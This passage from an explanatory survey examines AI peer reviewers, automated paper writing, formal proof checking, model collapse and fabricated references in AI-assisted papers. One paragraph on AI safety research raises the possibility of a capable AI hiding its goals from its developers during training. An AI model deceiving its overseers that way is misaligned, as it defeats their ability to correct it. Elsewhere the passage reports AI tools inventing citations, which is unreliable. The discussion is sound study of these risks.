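In the other study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote new reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide which came from AI, and two editors then scored them on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human ones, and scored clearly higher on five qualities, including precision and balance.

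The two studies used different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. A short review can be precise and balanced but raise fewer points than a long one. The human reviewers may also have differed in quality between the journals.

In the cardiology study, AI did no better than human reviewers at matching the journal's final decisions. Its recommendations agreed with the decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts, while the majority view of the human reviewers agreed for 71.9%, excluding manuscripts with tied votes. All the rejected manuscripts were eventually published, so rejecting a paper may only delay a false claim unless the authors correct it or the next journal also catches it.

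Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, raised a significant issue and came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The pass rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were not significantly different from that reviewer's.

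The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. The limit may have raised the AI reviewers' averages, since they had to leave out their weaker points. The AI reviewers still made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. Common causes were unfamiliarity with a subfield's methods and losing track of material in long papers.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had mentioned, which supports adding an AI reviewer to a human panel. Further AI reviewers would add less, because their criticisms overlapped in 21.0% of comparisons, against 3.1% between human reviewers. So replacing three people with three models could reduce the number of different problems raised, even if each model writes a better review than each person.

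### The AAAI-26 trial

The largest test of this combination took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one labeled AI review in addition to its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could search the web for related work and run code to test calculations. It then drafted a review without scores or recommendations, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

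Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasm or hostility toward AI could have affected the ratings.

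Among the reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. But only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. An AI reviewer can find an error without affecting *c* if nobody acts on the finding.

Li sees another practical problem with AI reviews at journals, which usually require authors to respond to every comment. AAAI didn't require this for its AI reviews. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 points on a paper, and a long list of trivial objections could take authors weeks to answer without removing a false claim. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect this cycle of criticism and response.

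### How many errors AI reviewers catch

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published conference papers, one at a time. A model given a single prompt asking for a review caught 43% of them. The full AAAI system caught 64%, ranging from 76% of errors in technical correctness to 45% of errors concerning significance. The stage dedicated to significance had caught 53% of those errors, so the system lost some of its findings when it compiled the final review. An AI model created the errors and another model judged whether the reviews had caught them, which may make the test easier than finding researchers' real mistakes.

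We can apply these figures to the model of a spreading claim. Suppose each human reviewer catches 29% of errors, as Schroter and colleagues found, and two reviewers miss errors independently. Together they catch 1 − 0.71² ≈ 50%. Adding an AI reviewer that independently catches 64% raises the total to 1 − 0.71² × 0.36 ≈ 82%. If every published copy of a false claim prompts three manuscripts that repeat it, adding the AI reviewer lowers the number of new published copies per old one from 1.5 to about 0.54, so a claim that would have spread dies out instead.

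This calculation supports the optimists' argument, but it relies on generous assumptions. The two tests used different errors, and errors that are hard for people to find may also be hard for AI to find. A false background statement with a plausible reference may be harder to spot than a broken equation. The calculation also assumes that authors or editors remove every error a reviewer finds.

### An AI author with its own reviewer

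The AI Scientist is a single system that both writes and reviews papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it writes papers on machine learning. It uses existing language models to propose research ideas, searches a database of papers, and discards ideas that too closely resemble published work. It then writes code, runs experiments, and takes notes on the results. It uses these notes to fill in a conference paper template section by section, and it searches the literature over 20 rounds to add references.

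A component called the Automated Reviewer then assesses the paper. A model writes five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines. In another run, the model acts as area chair and uses the reviews to decide whether to accept the paper.

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had selected the three papers from a larger set, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, estimated that the system can produce a paper in 15 hours for about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review.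 The scientific community isn’t ready*. At that price, an automated reviewer would be very useful if it judged papers well, but dangerous if it were lenient.

To validate the Automated Reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. Balanced accuracy was 66% on papers from 2025, which the underlying model couldn't have seen in training, and the human figure from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment was the same. They concluded that the Automated Reviewer performed comparably with people.

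The two kinds of mistake behind these averages were very different.

| Mistake | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a paper that the conference (or other committee) rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Rejected a paper that the conference (or other committee) accepted | 17% | 52% |

An automated reviewer that accepts half of the papers a conference rejected is a weak filter, even if it also accepts most of the papers the conference accepted. The two columns come from different conferences, so the comparison is only approximate. Accuracy alone is even less informative, because the Automated Reviewer agreed with 65% of decisions on papers from 2017 to 2024, the same share as a program that rejected every paper.

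Even perfect agreement with past decisions wouldn't show that a reviewer can recognize true results. Conferences reject sound papers that seem unimportant or badly explained, and accept convincing papers that later turn out to be wrong. The papers that misreported the evidence on β-amyloid in muscle had all passed review, so a model that matched those decisions perfectly would have accepted them too.

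The team also used the Automated Reviewer to track progress and found that newer models produced papers with higher scores. The papers may well have improved, but we can't tell from the scores whether they became more accurate or only better at getting high marks from this reviewer, which may also rate text like its own more highly. Rerunning the experiments would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

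### Checking mathematics by computer

Mathematics offers the strongest outside check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The kernel rejects an invalid proof regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it, how persuasive the paper is, or how many AI systems share the same mistaken belief about the theorem.

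In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, meaning a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse (*Retraction Watch*, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, "New Math from OpenAI", 2026).

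About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (2026). Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a sign error that breaks the argument, so readers don't need to look for such errors in a checked proof. The other 400 or so papers still need a careful reader. Three withdrawals in one day were a good sign that people were reading them, but we can't tell from this how many errors remain.

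A successful check guarantees that the formal theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Another program can list the axioms and detect any steps that the author left unproved. But neither program can check whether the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0. An author who overlooks this could prove a theorem about something other than ordinary subtraction.

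The original conjecture may also be badly stated. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures from randomly chosen recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a second check by a model. Some of the counterexamples were almost certainly cases that the authors had forgotten to exclude, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, and a graph with a single vertex, which the model labeled a "literal counterexample". Such cases refute the conjecture as written, but probably not the idea behind it.

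Such a result can still mislead, even though its formal proof is correct. If a paper with the trivial counterexample announces in its abstract that the conjecture is false, people and AI systems may repeat that claim, and later researchers may abandon the real problem. Someone who understands the subject still has to compare that claim with the formal statement.

A formal check also can't establish that a result is new, important or properly credited. Jenne and colleagues note that when mathematicians tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, some solutions credited earlier work so poorly that they would have counted as plagiarism from a person. In September 2026, OpenAI published a checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" in *Live Science* (2026). In November, Buckmaster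 and Alpöge proved that this can happen without any outside force, as Tao (2026) explains in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity". Both proofs are correct, but seeing what the second adds requires knowledge of the field.

### What outside checks cost in other fields

The optimists' case becomes weaker as checks become slower and less decisive. The times in the table are rough, and individual studies vary widely.

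| Field | Outside check | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computer check of a formal proof | Often minutes, once someone has written the formal proof | A theorem that differs from the intended one |
| Machine learning | Rerun of the code, then tests on new data | Hours to weeks | Failed experiments that nobody reported |
| Laboratory biology | Repetition in another laboratory | Weeks to years | A real effect that depends on unreported details of the method |
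| Medical reviews | New literature search and recalculation; new trials for the underlying claim | Days to months; years for trials | Trials that nobody published |
| Conceptual research on AI safety | Experiments on current models, for some claims | Weeks to months, where possible | Whether the result holds for future systems |

Most machine learning experiments take place entirely on a computer, so the field seems close to ideal for checking results. But rerunning the code confirms only that it produces the reported number. If an AI author tried 50 variants and reported only the best one, the rerun would reproduce that result even if it was due to luck. Testing the method on new data and examining the complete record of experiments are stronger checks.

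In biology, AI can propose candidates much faster than laboratories can test them. The laboratory test of two AI-designed proteins for Agents4Science is good evidence about those designs. Many AI-written biology papers have no such test, so assessing them still depends on reviewers' judgment.

A medical review combines the results of earlier studies. AI could repeat the literature search, confirm that the references exist and recalculate the averages, which would catch many clerical errors. But if researchers never published their negative trials, an exact recalculation will reproduce the resulting bias. Correcting it requires data from trial registers or new patients.

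Conceptual research on AI safety has the fewest outside checks. A paper might argue that a sufficiently capable AI system would hide its goals from its developers during training. Researchers can look for this behavior in current models and can sometimes formalize part of the argument as a theorem, but neither method can settle what a system that doesn't yet exist would do. The field therefore relies heavily on whether readers find an argument convincing, and it has little protection if AI authors and AI reviewers are persuaded by the same bad argument.

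### Making replication faster

Critics object that real replication is too slow to keep up with AI-written papers. The large collaboration that repeated 100 psychology studies took several years, while a system like The AI Scientist can write a paper in less than a day. If outside checks remain that slow, they can cover only a tiny part of the record.

AI can considerably speed up reproduction, which means rerunning a study's analysis with the original data and code. Replication, by contrast, means collecting new data. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on reproducing results from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest tasks, an agent had to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The best agent solved 21% of these tasks. In December 2025, Kapoor reported that Claude Opus 4.5, using better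 tools, scored about 95% on them after the team corrected grading errors.

Because the benchmark used papers whose results were known to be reproducible, it shows that agents can do the routine work, but not that they notice when a published result is wrong. In an earlier experiment on social science papers, teams that left most of the work to AI reproduced far fewer results than human teams did, and found fewer major errors (Brodeur et al., 2025, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*). Those teams used AI tools from 2024, so the result is probably out of date.

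Reviewers could make such checks part of ordinary review. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, AI reviewers had access to the authors' code for 74% of the papers. One paper's method depended on solving a set of equations, and an AI reviewer suspected that the code would fail if two inputs became too similar. The reviewer ran a small test, and the code crashed. The authors could check this criticism by repeating the test instead of trusting the AI's judgment.

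But reproduction can't correct publication bias. If researchers test a false claim many times and publish only the results that are positive by chance, an AI agent can reproduce every published result from the original data. Only new data or the missing negative results would expose the false claim. AI can help design and analyze new studies, but it can't speed up patients' recovery or cell growth.

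Laboratories don't have to replicate every paper, however. A few papers often support a large body of later work, as four did for the belief about β-amyloid. AI could help identify such papers by tracing citations, and laboratories could then concentrate on testing their claims. But faster replication helps only if authors, reviewers and AI systems find the results and take them into account, and the contrary amyloid data went largely uncited.

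## Does training on AI-written text make models worse?

Model collapse is the damage that can build up when each new language model learns partly from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the early stage, a model loses rare content. In the late stage, its output no longer resembles the original data and often has very little variety. In science, rare content includes negative results, unusual methods and minority views, some of which turn out to be right.

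### How rare content disappears

Suppose that 1% of the papers in a field support a minority view, and that a developer trains a model on 100 of the field's papers, picked at random. The chance that none of the 100 supports the minority view is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the model can't learn that the view exists, and neither can any later model trained only on its output. Even if the first sample includes the view, the sample used to train the next model may still miss it, so each round adds another chance of losing the view permanently.

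If the process goes on long enough, only one view remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each view's chance of surviving equals its original share, so the minority view in this example has a 1% chance of taking over. Truth doesn't affect these odds, so a false claim that appears in only one paper is as likely to disappear as a true one. The danger is greatest when a false claim is common and the evidence against it is rare, as with β-amyloid in muscle.

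Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If an item appears λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving *t* rounds is at least 1 − exp(−λ/*t*). An item that originally appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds. With ten appearances, the minimum chance is 63%, and with one it is about 10%. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so a huge corpus doesn't protect a finding that only three papers report.

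### The bell curve example

The same thing happens to numbers. Suppose you take *n* measurements from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), estimate the curve's center and variance (a measure of spread), and draw *n* new numbers from the estimated curve. You then repeat the process using only the new numbers.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample of *n* points lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate averages only 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance. After *t* rounds of sampling and refitting, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)*ᵗ* times the original. With *n* = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. With *n* = 10,000, about 99% remains after 100 rounds.

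Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in nearly all runs, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant. According to Suresh and colleagues, the collapse takes roughly *n* rounds.

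There are other causes besides sampling. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or the training method may fail to find the best fit. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) also point out in *FORTIFAI* that AI systems usually favor likely words when they write. Even a perfect model used this way would produce too much common phrasing and too little of everything else.

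### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues posted their work as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this output, and so on for nine generations.

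The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is undecided between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later models, trained on generated text instead, scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

This result became famous, but it came from a small model whose successors were trained only on generated text. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable passages and so tends to reduce variety. The models' output was very repetitive, but penalizing repetition made performance worse.

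### Replacing old data or keeping it

Developers keep existing internet text when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two ways of handling data. Under replacement, each model learns only from the previous model's output. Under accumulation, developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it.

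The team trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose with each generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when synthetic data was added to it. The larger datasets produced by accumulation don't fully explain this difference, since models still got worse when the team replaced the old data with as much new synthetic data as the accumulated dataset contained.

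They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to noisy data. Each round uses the latest formula to generate new data and adds fresh random noise. Let *E* be the error of the first model. After *n* rounds, the error is

replacement: *E* × *n*

accumulation: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < 1.65 *E*.

When each round's data replace the earlier data, the noise from every round adds its full effect to the error. If the data accumulate instead, the newest data make up only 1/*i* of the total in round *i*, so their noise shifts the formula by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error has grown by a factor of 100 under replacement and about 1.63 under accumulation.

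Accumulation didn't prevent all damage. When the team trained models to generate pictures of faces, the models' error still rose slowly. The pictures continued to vary in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. The text experiments show the benefit of keeping the original data, but they don't compare human writing with AI writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written that data (the TinyStories collection).

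### When more data stops helping

The counter-reply came from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They asked whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows if a fixed share of the data is synthetic. In a simple version of their regression model, the error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *s*²*b*².

*n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, and σ² is the amount of random noise. *s* is the share of synthetic data, and *b*² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below *s*²*b*².

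Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that additional data eventually stops helping. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this research, gives the figure as 0.1%. Under the formula, the effect is smaller than these percentages may suggest. At 1%, the minimum error is only one ten-thousandth of *b*². If σ² and *b*² both equal 1, this minimum makes up most of the error only when there are more than 10,000 examples for each quantity to be learned. With 10% synthetic data, the threshold is 100.

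In tests on images of handwritten digits, the improvement from more data leveled off. In tests with GPT-2, a small language model, moderate amounts of synthetic text only slowed the improvement, though the researchers expect it to level off eventually. In their theory, giving synthetic data less weight didn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

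These results are consistent with Gerstgrasser's because the two teams made different assumptions about the errors in synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed random errors, which shrink as each generation gets more data, while Dohmatob and colleagues assumed a fixed difference from the truth, which more data can't average out. Both kinds of error occur in science. If a model sometimes overstates a sample size and sometimes understates it, the errors partly cancel, but if it repeatedly writes that zinc deficiency doubles the risk of insomnia, it makes the same error each time. The difference *b*² can still shrink if newer models write more accurately.

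Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that a training loop with no fresh outside data ends with a model that produces only one output. If every round includes even a small share of new real-world samples, the models match the truth on average, although each one is noisier than a model trained only on real data. Scientists add new measurements every day, which should protect the corpus from total collapse. But Borkar assumes that the fresh samples represent the world accurately, and published results are a biased selection of all results.

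### What people mean by collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the 28 papers they read for *Position*. Some are based on average error and require a sudden jump, any increase, or growth without limit. Dohmatob's is based on how much a model improves with more data. Others are based on changes in the output, such as less variety, blurring of distinct categories, loss of rare content, or content with no basis in the original data.

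Researchers can agree on a result and disagree about whether it shows collapse. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing. One language experiment in the 2023 preprint by Shumailov's team is open to the same disagreement, because the error rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

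Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, conclude that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add new data and improve their filters. They estimate that even under assumptions that make collapse certain, developers could train trillions of models on today's quantity of text before noticing it. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how fast.

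The proofs that accumulation works concern average error, and a view found in 1% of papers hardly affects an average. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) shows why this matters. Zhang repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output, starting from Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity and entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions over possible next words, so low entropy means the predictions are concentrated on a few words.

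| Generation | Entropy, generated text only | Perplexity, generated text only | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

With generated text only, perplexity improved for two generations while entropy was already falling, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would have thought the model was getting better. With 10% real text, perplexity ended slightly better than it started, but entropy fell by more than a third. Real text seems to have protected average performance without fully preserving variety in the output. Lower entropy isn't always bad, since a model also becomes more certain as it learns its task better. The table covers only one small model.

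Waiting longer to add real text back may also make a model harder to repair. In a separate experiment on children's stories, Zhang briefly retrained models from different generations on a mixture with 0.5% real text. Perplexity fell to 57 for the fourth-generation model, but only to 124 for the eighth. Longer training with 10% real text brought both models down to about 37–39.

### Why filtering changes the outcome

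Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They can discard bad output first, and the filter doesn't have to be perfect. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a model trained to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. When the model gave one answer, it was accurate to within 1% in 20% of cases. When it gave 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60% of cases, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate in only 19%. An outside checker could have picked out many good answers that the model's own probabilities failed to identify.

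Their theory predicts how good a filter has to be. Suppose a share *e* of the synthetic answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong. The filter keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. After filtering, the amounts left are (1 − *e*)φ and *e*ψ. With unlimited data, the next model learns the correct rule if the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones, which happens when

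*e* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Without a filter, ψ equals φ and the threshold is 50%. A filter that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 75%, so the next model still learns the right rule when nearly three quarters of the unfiltered answers are wrong. Above the threshold, it learns the opposite rule. The change is less abrupt in real training, because data are limited and most questions have more than two possible answers.

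If the filter is another model that makes the same errors as the writing model, its average performance can be misleading. Suppose it removes most errors but shares the writing model's error about zinc. It keeps 95% of the papers that repeat the false claim but only half of the papers that contradict it, because it classifies the correct statement as an error. For this topic, ψ is 0.95 and φ is 0.5, so the threshold falls to about 34%. If 40% of the unfiltered papers were wrong about zinc, the next model would learn the truth without the filter and the error with it.

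*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what a biased filter does over many rounds of training. In its regression model, the filter rejects data that lie too far from its estimate of the truth. This helps at first because it removes random errors. But if each round uses only filtered synthetic data, the models eventually converge on the filter's biased estimate. Making the filter stricter changes only how fast they converge.

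Suppose a treatment has no effect, but a filter's estimate is a 3% improvement and a poorly trained model's initial estimate is 10%. Filtering moves the model's estimate toward 3% and then keeps it there. A developer who tests the model only in the early rounds could see the estimate improve and conclude that the filter works. New measurements from patients could move the estimate toward zero, but only if the filter accepts them.

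The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on just 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better filter. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and used different models to select which ones to train on. Selection by the stronger Llama 3 gave worse results than selection by Llama 2. A filter's usefulness depends on how well it separates the writing model's good output from its bad output. Even an accurate filter can reduce variety if it keeps only the highest-scoring work, which is a concern if reviewers have similar tastes.

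### Collapse in a scientific corpus

*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) comes closest to testing collapse on scientific writing. In each of five rounds, Adapala had Gemma 2B, a small Google model, summarize arXiv papers and then trained it on its own summaries. One version of the experiment used all 100 summaries from each round, while another used mainly those whose wording overlapped enough with a reference summary.

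Adapala used the same kind of overlap to score the models on 50 other papers. Without a filter, the score fell by 3.5%, from 0.1746 to 0.1684. Randomly discarding summaries didn't help. With the filter, the final score was 0.1746, the same as at the start. Adapala reports a gain of 6.6%, but measures it from a dip after the first round. The experiment suggests that filtering prevented a small decline, but doesn't establish that the model improved.

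The filter also had a big advantage over reviewers because it could compare each summary with a reference. Reviewers have no reference for what a new paper's findings should be. And we can't learn from summaries of existing papers what happens when models generate new claims and later models are trained on them. A study of that would have to follow a scientific corpus through several generations of AI-written papers.

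Some features of scientific publishing favor the optimists. Old papers stay in archives, so developers can keep training on them, as in the accumulation experiments. Many AI-assisted papers also contain new data. If a biologist measures a protein and a model polishes the description, the measurement is still new evidence, even though the wording is partly synthetic. So the share of biomedical papers with signs of AI, 89% in December 2025, is not the synthetic share *s* in Dohmatob's formula. Fully generated papers with invented results add no new evidence about the world, but they appear to be much rarer.

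Repeated polishing by itself isn't model collapse, because the model doesn't change. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes training on generated text from repeatedly running text through the same model. Repeated runs can change the text, but they don't necessarily reduce its variety.

Peer review is an imperfect filter for training data. Rejected manuscripts often remain online as preprints, so a developer who collects papers from the web gets them anyway. Publication bias also makes the accepted papers unrepresentative, even if each one is correct. AI reviewers could improve the filter, but if they make the same mistakes as the models that authors use, they could make it worse on the topics where those models are wrong, as in the zinc example.

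Mathematics and programming are in a better position, because developers can train only on proofs and code that pass an outside check.

Most of the experiments also use a single line of models, whereas scientists write papers with models from several companies, and those companies may all train on those papers. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little research on the long-term effects of this shared training. Models could restore content that others have lost, or they could spread their mistakes to one another.

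### A worse model or a worse literature

A model can give worse answers about science even if its training works perfectly. If 19 out of 20 papers on zinc and insomnia repeat a false claim, a model that presents the claim as well established has learned the literature correctly. Model collapse is a different problem, in which the model fails to represent those papers accurately, perhaps by forgetting the one that contradicts the claim.

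The distinction affects both how researchers can detect the problem and what would fix it.

| | Worse model | Faithful model of a worse literature |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Training loses or distorts what the papers contain | The papers contain errors and the model learns them |
| Predicting unseen recent papers | Poor, at least on rare topics | Good |
| Answering questions settled by outside checks | Poor where training lost the answer | Poor where the papers are wrong |
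| What would help | Keeping old data, better training methods | Corrections, replications and published negative results |

Most collapse experiments measure a model's error on unseen text from the original source. For a model trained on the current literature, the equivalent test would use recent papers, but these may repeat the false claims in its training data, and the model would score higher for predicting them. Only a comparison with something outside the literature, such as a replication, would expose the problem.

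Better training methods can't solve it either. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues reduce collapse by ignoring any word that the model already predicts with high confidence, since models tend to be most confident about their own output. In tests where each generation received some new real text, this let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data. But the method preserves variety and can't recognize a false claim. If someone invented a new claim about zinc, the model wouldn't confidently predict most of the wording, so it would still learn from it.

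A model that has forgotten an obscure false claim produces fewer manuscripts repeating it than a model that has learned it faithfully, so forgetting also lowers *k*, the number of new manuscripts that repeat each published copy of a false claim. Collapse would raise *k* mainly for popular errors, by removing contrary evidence that might have made an author hesitate. Keeping all the old papers protects that evidence, but it also preserves the false claims, which models can pick up again through training or retrieval.

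Researchers could separate the two problems by training several models on data that differ only in the scientific papers included. One model's data would include only papers published before 2023, and another's would add later ones. Researchers could then test both models on the older papers and on claims that laboratories have since tried to replicate. If the second model did worse on the older papers, training on the later ones would have damaged what it learned from them. If it did equally well on the older papers but gave more wrong answers about the claims, the likely cause would be errors in the newer literature.

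## How many fabricated references reach published papers?

Fabricated references, which are citations to works that don't exist, are the best-measured of the errors that AI brings into the scientific record because they are easy to check. With a search engine, an editor can usually find out in a minute or two whether a cited paper on zinc exists, while finding out whether zinc deficiency causes insomnia requires studying patients. Researchers have searched millions of papers for fabricated references.

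Counting fabricated references requires care because no database lists every book, government report and regional journal, and a typing error in a title can keep a search from finding a real paper.

### References that match nothing

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), and a 10% sample of recent published articles from PubMed Central. They searched two large catalogs of scholarly work for each reference's title and found a close match 95.1% of the time. They then used a language model to set aside entries that weren't academic works and to repair garbled titles. That left 1.54% of references without a match, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

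Some real works failed every search, so the team didn't treat an unmatched reference as proof of fabrication. Instead, they used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. Roughly speaking,

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023.

If 1.0% of an archive's references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% have no match today, the method estimates that 0.4% of today's references are fabricated. It can't identify which of the unmatched references those are.

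| Archive | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Fabricated references that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in share of papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

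Assuming these trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 fabricated references entered the four archives in 2025. Few were in papers with many fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Rejecting the worst papers would therefore leave most of the fabricated references in place, and a reader who sees one invented title among 40 real ones has little reason to be suspicious.

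The estimate would be too high if something other than AI had made references harder to match after 2022. But arXiv subfields with stronger signs of AI writing tended to have higher rates of fabrication (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with stronger signs of it. The estimate could also be too low, because the team checked only titles. If a model attaches invented authors to a real title, the reference counts as real.

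The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors first used chatbots to improve their prose and only later used AI search tools and research assistants that supply references.

Papers with fabricated references came disproportionately from small teams and newcomers. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and about a third had published none. By 2025, the two groups were publishing about as much as each other.

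### Who gets the credit

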